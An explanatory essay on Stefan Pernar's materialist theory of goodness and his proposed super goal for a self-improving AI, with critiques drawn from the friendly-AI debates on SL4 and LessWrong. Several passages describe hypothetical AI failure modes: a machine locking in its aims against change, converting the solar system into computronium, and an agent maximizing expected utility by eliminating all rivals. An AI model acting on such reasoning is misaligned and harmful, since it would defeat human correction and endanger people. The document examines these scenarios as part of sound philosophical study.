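# Stefan Pernar on benevolence: a materialist definition of goodness and its use for AI

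## Who Stefan Pernar is and the debate he joined

Stefan Pernar wrote the novel *Jame5* and developed a theory of ethics in the second half of the 2000s. He meant the theory to settle what an artificial intelligence should want if it can redesign itself and may end up far more capable than the people who built it. Starting from natural selection, he defines good as whatever increases fitness, the biologists' word for success at surviving and reproducing, which he extends to beliefs, minds and machines. He first used this definition to work out a goal that engineers should give such a machine. Later he went further and held that any sufficiently rational mind would come to value compassion, whatever its engineers had intended.

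He argued for these views mostly online, on SL4 and AGI (two mailing lists about advanced AI and its consequences), on two blogs of his own, and in November 2009 in the comment threads of LessWrong, a forum about rationality. People in these places hoped to see a "friendly AI" built, meaning an AI that has great power over the world and reliably acts for the good of humans. Pernar shared this hope, but he disagreed with most of them about what "good" means and about whether a mind could be extremely intelligent without valuing goodness.

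### The novel, the essay and the blogs

Pernar's essay *Benevolence*, subtitled "a Materialist Philosophy of Goodness", is the most compact statement of his early theory. He formatted it like a conference paper, with an abstract, keywords and four references, and signed it as director of the corporate security office at Siemens in China. It reached readers through a message to the AGI list. Neither the message nor the essay has a firm date. The essay can't be earlier than 2006, when the newest book in its references was published, and it doesn't mention compassion, which was central to Pernar's thinking by 2009. A date around 2007 would fit this evidence but isn't certain.

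The rest of the chronology comes from Pernar's own comments on LessWrong. He wrote that he had spent two years on *Jame5* before he reached the insight from which everything else followed, and two more years refining and expanding the theory. He expected to need another year or two of reading before he could combine it all in one consistent text. Counting back from November 2009 puts his work on the novel at roughly 2005 to 2007. This fits his remark that in late 2007 he began to look for outside evidence for a prediction he had already made. In these comments he discussed the novel only as a step toward the theory, without describing its plot or arguments. His posts to SL4 are no better documented.

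He named one blog, jame5.com, after the novel and the other, rationalmorality.info, after "rational morality", his term for the ethics he derives from the wish to exist and the wish to be rational. He said his argument was spread across more than twenty linked posts, and he asked critics to read them in order before objecting. Few did, and some thought the request unreasonable. His most recent post at the time of the LessWrong debate was "Freedom in the evolving universe". He also pointed readers to his writing on "rational spirituality" and was working on a long reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose analysis of evolution he thought badly flawed.

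Readers can still consult the essay and the LessWrong comments. The blog posts survive only in passages that Pernar and his critics copied into that debate. The comments date from November 2009. No later dated statement by Pernar on AI or ethics has turned up, and neither has the single consistent text he promised.

### Why a self-improving AI needs a carefully chosen goal

The worry Pernar met on the lists starts with a machine good enough at programming to improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so its abilities may grow well past those of its makers, but its aims need not improve with them. The machine judges any change to itself by its current aims, and a change that would give it different aims will usually count as a loss by those aims. Early on, while it still alters itself clumsily, its aims may drift by accident. Once it can foresee the effects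 of its changes, it will tend to lock in whatever aims it then has. If so, its designers may be able to shape its aims only at the beginning.

A machine with a bad aim may still have reason to treat people well if it needs them to get anything done. The LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence* (last updated in 2012 and unrelated to Pernar's essay) distinguishes two kinds of benevolence. A mind can value human welfare for its own sake, as a final value, or it can treat people well because cooperation serves some other purpose, as a shopkeeper may be honest to keep customers. The second kind can arise without anyone programming it, but it lasts only as long as cooperation is useful, and a machine that can do everything for itself doesn't need to cooperate. The entry therefore concludes that a general AI must have benevolence among its final values to have a good effect on humanity. Pernar's later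 theory is essentially an attempt to show that an AI's practical reason to cooperate never runs out.

A benevolent goal for an AI is hard to state. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had proposed training an AI to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and rewarding it for producing more of what it recognised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher who did most to shape the friendly AI debate, objected that such a machine might fill the universe with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) includes Hibbard's answer that a system that reads expressions better than humans do will not be fooled by a picture that would not fool a human.

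Hibbard is surely right that a capable machine could tell a picture from a person, but this doesn't answer the objection. The machine learns what to pursue from examples of smiling people, and those examples fit "happy human" and "anything shaped like a smile" about equally well. If it learns to pursue the shape, it can keep making smile shapes even when it knows that its makers meant happy humans.

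Hibbard and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this for years. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated any general problem with learning from reward. Yudkowsky's position was that one can always appeal to some "different algorithm" that avoids the trouble in an unspecified way. Hibbard sent the message to the SL4 and AGI lists and two transhumanist lists, so people who followed any of them saw the whole dispute.

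Another proposal was to let the goal evolve. The investor Steve Jurvetson raised the possibility on his blog, where one reader suggested that humans and their creations could avoid a war over finite resources by growing into a deep symbiosis. Jurvetson posted Yudkowsky's response in *can friendly ai evolve*: "Evolving Friendly AI looks impossible." Natural selection, Yudkowsky wrote, optimises only for genetic fitness. A gene variant spreads if it leaves more copies of itself, and its effect on anyone's welfare matters only where welfare affects the number of copies. Pernar accepts this premise almost word for word but draws the opposite conclusion. He reasons that if selection keeps only what is fit, then our talk of goodness has been tracking fitness all along. Much of the later dispute is about whether he has discovered something about goodness or is talking about something else.

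Pernar also wanted the goal settled because of conflict between people. In the introduction to the essay, he grants that everyone would choose to improve their own condition rather than worsen it. But people disagree about what counts as an improvement, and they share one world in which their different versions cannot all come true. Philosophers have argued about morality and the division of resources for millennia, and these differences have led to countless wars. A self-improving artificial general intelligence, which Pernar abbreviates as SIAGI, would become one more weapon in those conflicts if it lacked a well-defined "super goal", the highest goal that all its other goals serve.

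### Two proposals Pernar builds on

In a document of May 2004, Yudkowsky made his own proposal, that an AI work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, rather than rely on a written list of good things. Suppose someone wants a diamond and asks for box A, believing the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. A literal-minded helper hands over box A, while a helper that extrapolates hands over box B, because the person would have asked for it with better information. CEV applies the same correction to everybody's wishes at once, and also includes what people would want if they reasoned longer and more clearly than they do now.

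"Coherent" refers to how people's extrapolated wishes combine. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a wish to count along with the number of people who have it, so a faint, muddled preference shared by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Where wishes cancel out, the machine has no mandate to act on them.

This approach is attractive because programmers do not have to know in advance what is good. But nobody can check the answer against an independent standard, and people's wishes might not converge at all. Pernar wanted such a standard, so his essay defines goodness first and then uses CEV to limit what the machine may do in the name of goodness. For instance, the machine may not give someone a mere illusion of personal growth, since that would go against the person's CEV. Pernar uses the term more loosely than Yudkowsky, who meant CEV as a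 procedure for humanity as a whole. Pernar applies it to individuals, which leaves out the difficult problem of combining different people's wishes.

His other starting point comes from Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AI company Novamente and founded a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence. Three months before Yudkowsky's document, Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth" as an ethical principle for the transition to a world with minds greater than ours. Its three values are happiness, the growth of minds into something richer, and each being's freedom to choose. A machine that pursued only joy could keep everyone in a pleasant stupor, and one that pursued only growth could force people through improvements they never asked for. Respect for choice prevents both, but it also lets some people choose neither joy nor growth.

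Pernar keeps the voluntary part unchanged, so growth remains optional in his scheme. But Goertzel's 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern* equates growth with an increase in the complexity of patterns, and Pernar objects that this doesn't specify which growth is desirable. A tumour's patterns, for example, may also grow more complex. Pernar's theory uses fitness to determine which growth is desirable.

His essay ends with humans merging into the machine. Most newcomers will find this the strangest part, but it was less strange to others in the debate. When Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, and Goertzel, one of its friendlier critics, listed their points of agreement in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), enhancing humans by merging them with technology was among the first.

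### Utility functions, moral facts and the step from "is" to "ought"

Much of the hostility Pernar met in 2009 arose because he and his readers used the same words differently. After readers downvoted several of his comments, he complained that people were punishing what they did not understand. One reader answered that most of the forum's members were moral anti-realists, and that by "rationality" they meant only good methods for forming accurate beliefs and achieving goals, whatever those goals were. That answer draws on three ideas from philosophy and economics.

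A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them, usually by giving each outcome a number. Take the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible and serves as the standard example of a capable mind with an arbitrary goal. Its utility for any outcome is the number of paperclips in it. Offer it a plan that yields 100 paperclips for certain and another with an even chance of 300 or none. It multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up:

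- certain plan: 1 × 100 = 100
- gamble: 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150

The machine takes the gamble. If the gamble also destroys a town, the sum is still 150, because it has no term for towns. The machine has made no mistake by the forum's understanding of rationality, since it believed nothing false and chose the plan that best served its goal. Pernar calls the goal itself irrational, which requires a richer notion of reason.

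Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, "torturing people for fun is wrong" is like "the Earth is round" in that a society that unanimously denied it would be mistaken. An anti-realist denies that there are such facts and may say that the sentence about torture expresses disapproval or reports a community's standards. Anti-realists can still disapprove of torture as strongly as realists do. The reader who answered Pernar gave the usual grounds for anti-realism on the forum: morality does not appear in physics, which describes the universe at its most basic level, and the accidents of evolution and culture seem enough to explain people's moral feelings.

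Two meanings of "universal" also confused the debate. A universal value can be one that is right for every mind or one that every mind in fact holds. A moral realist can believe that cruelty is wrong for everyone and also that many minds are cruel and will never learn that it is wrong. Pernar needs to connect the two meanings, because a moral truth would not protect anyone from a powerful AI that could ignore it.

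The last idea goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, "you ought to take this vaccine" does not follow from the fact that the vaccine prevents measles. However many facts about measles we add, the conclusion still needs a premise that contains an "ought", such as "you ought to avoid measles".

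Hibbard had raised a version of this objection against the Singularity Institute in his *SIAI critique*, which he posted to both the AGI and SL4 lists. The defence was that the institute's guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard replied that values can only be derived from values. If he was right, a machine that starts with no values can never acquire any just by thinking.

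A theory that begins with natural selection is vulnerable here, because "this trait survived" is a statement of fact. On LessWrong, Pernar answered that two acts of will, the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, are enough to get from "is" to "ought". In the earlier essay, he offered no such argument and went straight from what survives to what is good.

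## The essay: goodness as fitness, and a goal for AI

### Good is what is left

Pernar finds no goodness in food itself, even though it tastes good to people. Some of our ancestors enjoyed overeating whenever they could, and their reserves carried them through the winter when a harvest fell short. Those who did not enjoy it starved and left no descendants. We inherited the enjoyment and call what we enjoy good, though no one ever decided that eating is good. Pernar sums this up as "good is what is left", and he wants the formula to cover morality and economics as well as appetite.

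The definition is materialist because it requires only organisms that copy themselves with small errors and surroundings in which some copies do better than others. It doesn't require a god to set the standard, or a property of goodness that existed before life began.

The winter story explains why people have a certain taste, but because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", that explanation alone gives no reason to approve of the taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, scientists who ask where morality comes from usually want to know its history, while moral philosophers are more likely to want its justification.

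The appetite isn't even a reliable sign of fitness today. Where food is plentiful it shortens lives, though it feels as good as it ever did. Pernar partly anticipates this. He writes that a child is evidence of its parents' fitness but not yet of its own, so what a creature inherits is only a "best guess" that may prove wrong in new surroundings.

### Metasystem transitions

Pernar extends the formula from appetites to beliefs using the metasystem transition, an idea from Valentin Turchin, who studied control in machines and living things. A metasystem transition is the evolution of a new level of control over parts that were independent before. Turchin and Cliff Joslyn describe the steps in *The Metasystem Transition*, a page of Principia Cybernetica, a web project on evolutionary philosophy. First, a system is copied, perhaps with variations. Then the copies are joined into a larger system,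 with an added mechanism that controls them.

Animals arose from single cells in this way. At first, control did little more than hold the cells together, and organs and nervous systems came later. Computers have a similar history. A mechanical calculator does arithmetic, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and a translator for a language such as Fortran produces the program.

Turchin described the evolution of the mind as a series of such transitions, and Pernar adds two more. In the table, movement controls an animal's position, and each later activity controls the one in the row above it.

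| Level | Turchin | Pernar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | movement | movement |
| 1 | simple reflex | simple reflex |
| 2 | complex reflex | complex reflex |
| 3 | associating | associating |
| 4 | human thinking | imagination |
| 5 | culture | human thinking |
| 6 | | beliefs |
| 7 | | charisma, and to a lesser degree science |

An animal that can form associations can acquire new reflexes within its lifetime, whereas its ancestors could gain them only through lucky mutations. Pernar thinks the jump from association to human thought is too large for one transition. Imagination would make it more gradual, because it lets an animal practise a skill outside the situations that require it.

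Pernar cites a passage on play from Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), in which a kitten stalks a piece of paper on a string like prey, even though it has bitten the paper many times and knows it is inedible.

Turchin had already included imagination in this transition. For him, controlling associations means connecting things one has never experienced together. Someone without a hammer may see that a bronze bust of Napoleon would drive a nail. Turchin calls this ability imagination and says it distinguishes humans from animals. Pernar therefore splits one transition in two. He has some grounds for this, since Turchin grants that the higher animals have the rudiments of imagination, but nothing later in the essay depends on the split.

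The upper rungs are more important. Pernar replaces culture with "beliefs" because he considers culture only one of the things that control what a person thinks, along with personal ideologies, scientific insights, biases, faulty memories and misunderstandings. Above beliefs he puts charisma, with science as a weaker influence. In his last chapter, Turchin puts science above everything else evolution has produced, so Pernar evidently had a lower opinion than Turchin of how people come by their convictions.

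### Why beliefs are arbitrary

Someone born in another century or country would hold different beliefs. Pernar infers that humans can believe practically anything and that the content of their beliefs is essentially random. Natural selection can then act on beliefs as it acts on mutations, which also arise regardless of their usefulness. The same applies to moral convictions, so whatever people call virtue or vice is just part of the set of beliefs that hasn't gone extinct yet.

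Pernar thinks that, apart from a few narrow cases, nobody can tell which of the surviving beliefs are fit, so calling one better than another is speculation until selection has eliminated one of them. He applies this to humans too, whom he doesn't consider necessarily fitter than cockroaches. If humans destroyed themselves in a nuclear war, opposable thumbs and a large brain would turn out to be worse for survival than a high tolerance for radiation.

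The ladder shows at most that beliefs control thoughts, not that beliefs do well only when the people who hold them do well. A vow of celibacy, for example, can be fit in the sense that it passes from monk to novice for centuries, even though those who keep it have no children and so are not fit in the biologist's sense.

Even among animals, the sturdy individual is not always what lasts. Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that steel skin is no use to an organism that ends up with one percent less reproductive capacity. Pernar moves between the fitness of genes, beliefs, persons and species without a rule for cases where they conflict. In Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Ethics*, Francis Heylighen and Turchin treat such conflicts as the main unsolved problem for any ethics of this kind, because what is best for a part is generally not best for the whole.

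### From "do good" to permanent bliss

Pernar argues that any self-improving AI, or SIAGI, would have to keep raising its own fitness, because it would realise that otherwise a rival that did so would eventually replace or marginalise it.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has objected to a similar idea. In a passage reproduced in *the selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Pernar's argument requires a machine that foresees competition and has goals it can pursue only if it survives, but the machine doesn't need a survival instinct. Pernar doesn't consider a machine that expects no rivals.

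Suppose engineers give the machine the super goal "do good". Since good means fit, the machine may interpret this as "increase fitness" and begin with its own. It then converts all the matter and energy it can reach into computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible.

The engineers might instead try the goal "do good toward humanity". The machine then tries to increase humanity's fitness. It reasons that hostile alien SIAGIs may exist and that humanity's best defence is enormous computing power, so it turns the solar system into computronium.

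Pernar's solution, which he admits is counterintuitive, is to tell the machine to treat individual humans as if they were already maximally fit. He explains what this would involve by dividing the history of the universe into four phases. The first lasted from the big bang to the first molecules that copied themselves. In the second, living things adapted passively to their environment. The third began when they could move and react to their environment, and the fourth began when humans started to remake it with tools.

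During the third phase, genes came to encode a model of the state in which a creature does best, such as being well fed, protected and able to reproduce. Memes, the ideas and habits that pass from mind to mind, later added to this model. A creature feels joy when it comes near its optimal state. It suffers, as a warning, when it enters a condition that made its ancestors less likely to pass on their genes.

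A machine that treated people as maximally fit would make sure the alarm never had reason to go off. It would read all of a person's genes and memes and build an environment that suits every one of them. A woman who loves cake would live where cake does no harm. If she also believes that hard work is always rewarded, it would always be rewarded there. She would be free from selection and would never discover a shortcoming in herself. Pernar describes her state as permanent bliss.

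Giving each person a separate world also removes the conflict between people's different ideas of improvement. But the separation is a serious drawback. Two people who each believe they are the greatest living poet can't both be right in the same world, and it is unclear how they could stay friends.

Pernar worries that without selection pressure nobody can become fitter, and that people who know they will never grow will suffer from knowing it. He considers this the only suffering that the plan can't remove. He appeals to CEV to rule out having the machine fake their progress.

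Goertzel had made growth a separate value to prevent a similar outcome he called the "universal orgasm," in which one wave of joy fills the universe and mind and intelligence no longer exist. Pernar tries to derive the value of growth from the concern with suffering alone. If being unable to grow is painful, a machine whose only goal is to prevent suffering still has a reason to let people grow.

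The argument works only for people who want to grow. Someone content to stay as they are doesn't feel the pain, so the machine has no reason to offer them more. The argument also requires the blissful person to miss growing, but her bliss depends on not knowing that she is unfit. If she thinks she is already perfectly fit, she has no growth to miss.

### Two ways to allow growth

Pernar offers two schemes for growth under the machine's guidance. One allows only as much suffering as people would feel anyway from being unable to grow, and puts that suffering to use. The other allows any amount of suffering, provided it leads to much greater growth and the person receives at least as much reward in return.

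Suppose a woman in permanent bliss suffers 10 units a year from knowing she can't grow, and that each unit of suffering she puts into learning gives her one unit of growth. The numbers here are invented.

| Arrangement | Suffering | Joy in return | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss without growth | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal suffering | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Suffering offset by reward | 100 | 100 or more | 100 |

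Minimal suffering is clearly better than bliss without growth, since she suffers no more and also grows. It is harder to compare with the offset scheme, which involves ten times as much suffering but leaves her with a balance of zero or better, while minimal suffering leaves her at minus 10. Whether the offset scheme is preferable depends on whether joy can cancel pain. Marathon runners seem to think it can, at least when they have chosen to run the race.

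### Merger with the machine and the final goal

Once people have grown enough, the machine gradually restores the selection pressures it had suspended, until natural selection acts on them in full force. By then the machine will have put far more effort into its own fitness than any person could. Pernar concludes that a human mind at this stage will want to merge with the machine, because it wants to be fitter still and its guardian is the fittest thing it knows of.

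Pernar concedes that this prospect does "not sound appealing from a human perspective", but considers it the logical conclusion of how people should use a SIAGI. To make it more acceptable, he keeps growth optional, as Goertzel did. He also sees a parallel with Buddhism, in which a person reaches Nirvana through the Four Noble Truths and the Noble Eightfold Path. He describes Nirvana as ceasing to exist, a reading many Buddhists would reject.

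The parallel is hard to reconcile with "good is what is left". If the individual ceases to exist in the merger, only the machine is left. Pernar could answer that the pattern of the person's mind survives inside it. Heylighen and Turchin similarly hoped that the organisation of a mind would outlast its body, which they called "cybernetic immortality". But they left open whether such minds would do better as a single being or as a society of separate ones. Pernar assumes that joining the fittest entity is always the fittest move, although a population of different minds might survive a disaster that would destroy a single one.

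The essay ends with the super goal Pernar recommends, which has three clauses:

- Minimise all involuntary human suffering.
- Turn any suffering that is unavoidable towards growth.
- Repay voluntary suffering that contributes to a person's growth with at least as much joy.

Pernar defines suffering as the negative experience of moving away from one's own model of optimal fitness, as encoded by genes and memes, and joy as the positive experience of moving towards it. He defines growth as an "absolute increase" in the individual's fitness. Joy and growth therefore don't always occur together. For example, eating cake may bring someone closer to the state their genes encode as ideal while making them less fit.

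The goal uses both growth schemes, and consent determines which one applies. The machine minimizes unavoidable suffering and makes it useful. If people volunteer for more, it must give them joy in return. This division is sensible and deals with the main worry about the offset scheme, that a machine might put people through agony and compensate them afterwards.

### Does the goal follow from the definition?

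Pernar infers that whatever survives selection must have been fitter than the alternative that died out. If "fitter" just means "surviving", this is true by definition and explains nothing. Opponents of natural selection have long made this complaint, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists have often given grounds for it by defining fitness as actual reproduction.

The philosophers Pence and Ramsey credit two papers from the late 1970s with a solution that treats fitness as a propensity. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, identical twins are equally fit even if lightning kills one before they have children. Pernar could adopt this view, but his formula would have to become "good is what tends to be left". An extinct people or belief might then have been better than the one that replaced it.

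The propensity view would also help the machine. Pernar calls any verdict on untested beliefs speculation, yet he wants the machine to increase the fitness of people it is protecting from the test. If fitness is a propensity, the machine could estimate how well those people would do if tested, as an engineer estimates a bridge's strength without making it collapse.

But how well a creature would do depends on where it lives. Mice breed fast and die young, which works where death is likely and food is plentiful. Elephants live long and breed slowly, which Heylighen and Turchin describe as the better strategy where dangers are under control and resources are limited. Neither animal is fitter in an absolute sense. Moreover, the machine in Pernar's scheme builds the environment. A person whose world suits all their genes and memes is maximally fit there, so no growth is left to pursue. To speak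 of an absolute increase, Pernar would need to say which range of environments counts, and that choice would determine much of what the machine treats as good.

Pernar also wants to protect people from selection, which is odd in a theory that equates goodness with fitness. He does this to prevent the computronium outcome, but he grants that computronium would increase fitness, so by his definition it should be good. He treats it as a failure, and nearly every reader will agree, so he and they must be judging it by some other standard. He might have argued that a machine that consumes everything around it endangers its own survival, and his later idea of continued co-existence is close to this argument. The essay doesn't make it, and instead changes the machine's instructions while keeping the definition.

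Most of the final goal also comes from outside the definition, which supplies only the idea that growth should aim at fitness. If suffering is an alarm that protects fitness, the definition gives no reason to minimise it. People born unable to feel pain, for example, often injure themselves badly. The voluntary part comes from Goertzel, and the ban on faked growth comes from CEV. The rule that joy must at least equal suffering seems to come from an ordinary sense of fairness.

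Pernar therefore needs premises he hasn't stated, though this doesn't make his goal a bad one. Others who started from similar ideas were more open about their premises. Goertzel accepted that reasoning about ethics must stop at premises that reason alone can't choose. Heylighen (1994) had already called long-term fitness "the fundamental good", but he presented it as the basic value of a philosophical system. He and Turchin denied that anyone can derive values from facts about nature.

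In the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin says that studying train schedules won't help you choose a train if you don't know where you are going. He believed that ethical teachings at odds with evolution would eventually disappear, but he also asked why he should care about the plan of evolution. His answer was a "will to immortality", the wish to leave a lasting contribution to the universe, and he thought that no knowledge or logic could force it on someone who lacked it. Pernar adopted Turchin's ladder without this last step. He came much closer to Turchin when he later added the desire to exist and the desire to be rational.

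## The blogs: compassion as a condition of lasting existence

By November 2009, Pernar had worked out the premises that his essay lacked. When a LessWrong reader asked what he had to assume, he gave a summary "in brevity bordering on libel". His other comments and a few quoted blog passages fill the gaps. In order, the argument for rational morality runs as follows:

1. Existing is better than not existing.
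2. A maxim, meaning a rule an agent acts on, says what anyone ought to do only if the agent can want everyone to follow it.
3. So an agent that wants to go on existing must care about the existence of others as it does about its own.
4. Its utility function therefore becomes "ensure continued co-existence".
5. Being rational is the best way to serve this goal. A rational agent respects what all other agents want, even the irrational ones, and looks for the compromise that provokes the least opposition.
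6. Such an agent will be compassionate. Compassion arises as a subgoal, without anyone programming it in.

The talk of compromise in step 5 comes from a blog passage that Tim Tyler, a critic with his own evolutionary ethics, copied into the debate.

For step 2, Pernar cites Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't want his rule to be universal. Pernar needs this step because step 1 only describes a preference. He says that making the preference universal turns it into a prescription.

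Step 3 doesn't follow, though. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will hold only one of them. Each can consistently want everyone in that position to try to save himself. Making "preserve yourself" universal gives us "let everyone preserve themselves", not "preserve everyone". Kant argues separately that we should help others because nobody can want a world without help, since everyone will need some eventually. That is plausible for humans, but a machine that never needed help could want such a world without contradicting itself.

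Pernar also argues for his goal without relying on Kant. In LessWrong's *Open Thread* (2009), he calls a utility function irrational if pursuing it eventually leaves the agent unable to gain any more utility. He writes that continued co-existence seems to be the only goal that doesn't end with the agent's termination.

If an agent has the same probability of being destroyed every year, its expected lifespan in years is 1 divided by that probability, counting the year in which it is destroyed.

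| Policy | Utility per year | Yearly risk | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit others and make enemies | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Co-exist | 6 | 1% | 600 |
| Eliminate all rivals | 6 | 0.1% | 6,000 |

The first two rows show why Pernar's idea is sensible, since a patient agent gives up some profit to avoid making enemies. But the third row beats both, and the definition of rationality doesn't exclude it. One reader answered Pernar that you don't need to co-exist with anyone you can out-compete and turn into paperclips. Tyler added in the same *Open Thread* that an agent's fate depends a lot on its strength relative to others, and that living things have lasted for billions of years with other goals.

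### From arbitrary beliefs to a universal value

On LessWrong, Pernar kept his old definition of goodness, "That is good which increases fitness", and called it the central point in his thinking. But his view of beliefs had changed a great deal. In his earlier essay, he had treated the content of beliefs as essentially random and said that ranking surviving beliefs by fitness was, with few exceptions, speculation. By 2009 he had picked out one value, compassion, that he said "any sufficiently rational mind" would recognise.

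Pernar can partly reconcile these views. As he told his critics, mutations are random but what survives isn't. Eyes evolved in many separate lineages from mutations that had nothing to do with seeing, and people could similarly arrive at compassion from many different starting beliefs. This explains how a random process might have a predictable result, but not how Pernar can announce the result so early, since humans are a young species and, by the essay's standard, haven't yet shown that they are fitter than cockroaches.

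The new goal also fits badly with the essay's ending, in which people merge with the machine. If everyone merges into a single mind, there is no one else left for it to co-exist with.

### The evidence from evolution

Pernar took his most general evidence from Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*. Turchin writes that the law of evolution is probabilistic, that it prohibits some things but prescribes nothing unequivocally, and that an ethical teaching whose goals conflict with it will perish.

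A law that only prohibits still permits many kinds of community. Slave-owning societies were cruel, yet they lasted for thousands of years. The Shakers, a Christian sect, were pacifists and shared their property, but they were also celibate, and only a handful of them are left. Compassion may help a community last, but the passage Pernar quotes doesn't mention it.

Several readers asked why they should care what evolution favours. Pernar replied that they already did, since none of them would step in front of a train. The commenter wedrifid was glad to exist but felt no loyalty to evolution, which would eventually discard humanity. When a reader compared evolution to gravity, which a rocket can escape, Pernar answered that resisting evolution is like hovering a space shuttle at ten kilometres, because the shuttle will eventually come down however much fuel it carries.

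Pernar is right that nobody can opt out of the conditions of survival. But someone who destroyed every competitor and then did whatever they liked would also have met those conditions, and the reader could almost agree to "alignment" with evolution if it included that.

Pernar also quoted Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. Darwin thought that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his own tribe, but that a tribe with many loyal, brave and sympathetic members would defeat its rivals. So sympathy can spread even when it doesn't benefit the individual. But here it spreads because one tribe conquers another, and Darwin lists patriotism and obedience alongside it. Such selection could favour kindness to fellow members together with ruthlessness to outsiders, whereas Pernar's argument requires concern for the other, including those on the losing side.

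The biologist David Sloan Wilson, whose work Pernar also cites, defends a modern version of Darwin's idea called multilevel selection, in which individuals compete within groups while the groups compete with one another. Suppose everyone in a tribe has one child plus a fraction of a child equal to the tribe's share of helpers, and helping reduces each helper's total by a tenth of a child.

| | Helpers, then shirkers | Next generation | Share of helpers |
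|---|---|---|---|
| Tribe A | 80, 20 | 136, 36 | falls from 80% to 79% |
| Tribe B | 20, 80 | 22, 96 | falls from 20% to 19% |
| Both tribes | 100, 100 | 158, 132 | rises from 50% to 54% |

The share of helpers falls within each tribe but rises overall, because the tribe with more helpers grows faster. If the tribes never mix, shirkers eventually take over, because their share keeps rising in both. Helping lasts only if groups break up and re-form in a way that keeps bringing helpers together.

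From the 1960s, most biologists thought selection between groups was too weak to matter. They explained helping mainly by kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives spreads because the relatives often carry it too. Many theorists now regard kin selection and multilevel selection as two ways of doing the same calculation. But when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature* in 2010, more than a hundred biologists signed a reply, and biologists still disagree about which method reveals the real causes and how much competition between groups shaped humans.

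Pernar therefore had good reason to treat multilevel selection as a serious theory. But it explains cooperation under particular conditions, such as limited mixing between groups, whereas he needs a result that holds for every rational mind.

### The evidence from religion

Pernar's most direct evidence for compassion came from *The Great Transformation*, in which Karen Armstrong, a historian of religion, traces how traditions in China, India, Israel and Greece came to put compassion at their centre during the first millennium BC. Pernar says he had predicted such a convergence before he knew of it, began looking for it in late 2007, and found her book a year later.

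A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, but someone who spends a year looking for agreement between religions will probably find some. Many religions have also agreed on animal sacrifice and on the authority of men over women, but Pernar doesn't conclude that every rational mind would endorse either.

The commenter CronDAS objected that compassion evolved only once, as part of mammalian biology, and asked for an example of an intelligent non-mammal that had it. Pernar replied that humans are the only known case of human-level rationality. He thought Zoroaster, Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus lived far enough apart to make the evidence "as good as it gets for now". That may be the best evidence available, but four teachers with the same kind of brain, all raised by human parents, tell us little about minds built in some other way.

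They weren't as disconnected as Pernar supposed, either. The Persian Empire, where Zoroaster's religion flourished, ruled Judea for two centuries and reached the Indus. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) makes fun of a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes centuries of movement towards one ethical outlook as a sign that the outlook is objectively true. One speaker says that by the same reasoning, ties must be the objectively correct fashion. The other asks whether it would be stronger evidence if a dozen civilisations had adopted ties independently, whereas in reality they got the idea from one another.

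A commenter called Robin suggested better evidence, the morality-like behavior of dogs, wolves and perhaps some birds. Pernar at first called this so far off the mark that it bordered on the random, but it would have helped his case. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago, so if some birds do show compassion, it probably evolved more than once. Robin thought there was a fair case that evolution gives social animals some kernel of morality. This claim is more modest than Pernar's and much easier to defend.

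### Objections to the derivation

The reader who had asked for Pernar's premises immediately rejected the first one. The reader objected that a paperclip maximizer doesn't prefer its own existence and would rather have its parts used for paperclips. Pernar answered that any being with a goal must exist at least long enough to achieve it.

This is correct, but it gives the agent a reason to survive only until its goal is achieved. A Pacific salmon, for example, has to stay alive until it spawns, and then it dies. An agent whose goal is never finished has a more lasting reason, but its existence is still only a means. The paperclip maximizer would sacrifice itself if that produced more paperclips. Step 1 is the claim that existence is better than non-existence without qualification, and Pernar's answer doesn't establish that.

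The same reader saw no reason why every being should want its maxims to be universal. Pernar replied that any being that aims at something objectively good must want this. The reader then asked why a paperclip maximizer would aim at something objectively good. Pernar had assumed that the agent already cares about morality, which is what he needed to show.

Another objection was that Bob could know compassion is good without minding if Jenny disagrees, just as he can know the Earth is round without caring whether she thinks it is flat. Kant could accept this, since his test is only whether Bob could want everyone to follow his rule, and Bob might pass without trying to convert Jenny. The paperclip maximizer is a harder case because it has no interest in applying the test.

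Philosophers still defend the idea that rationality entails morality. In *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (2025), Carrier argues that moral facts are logically necessary properties of rational agents, and derives them from rationality together with the facts of a situation. If moral facts depend partly on the situation, a machine that doesn't need anyone else may face different ones from a person who does. Pernar would have to show that compassion is required whatever the agent's situation.

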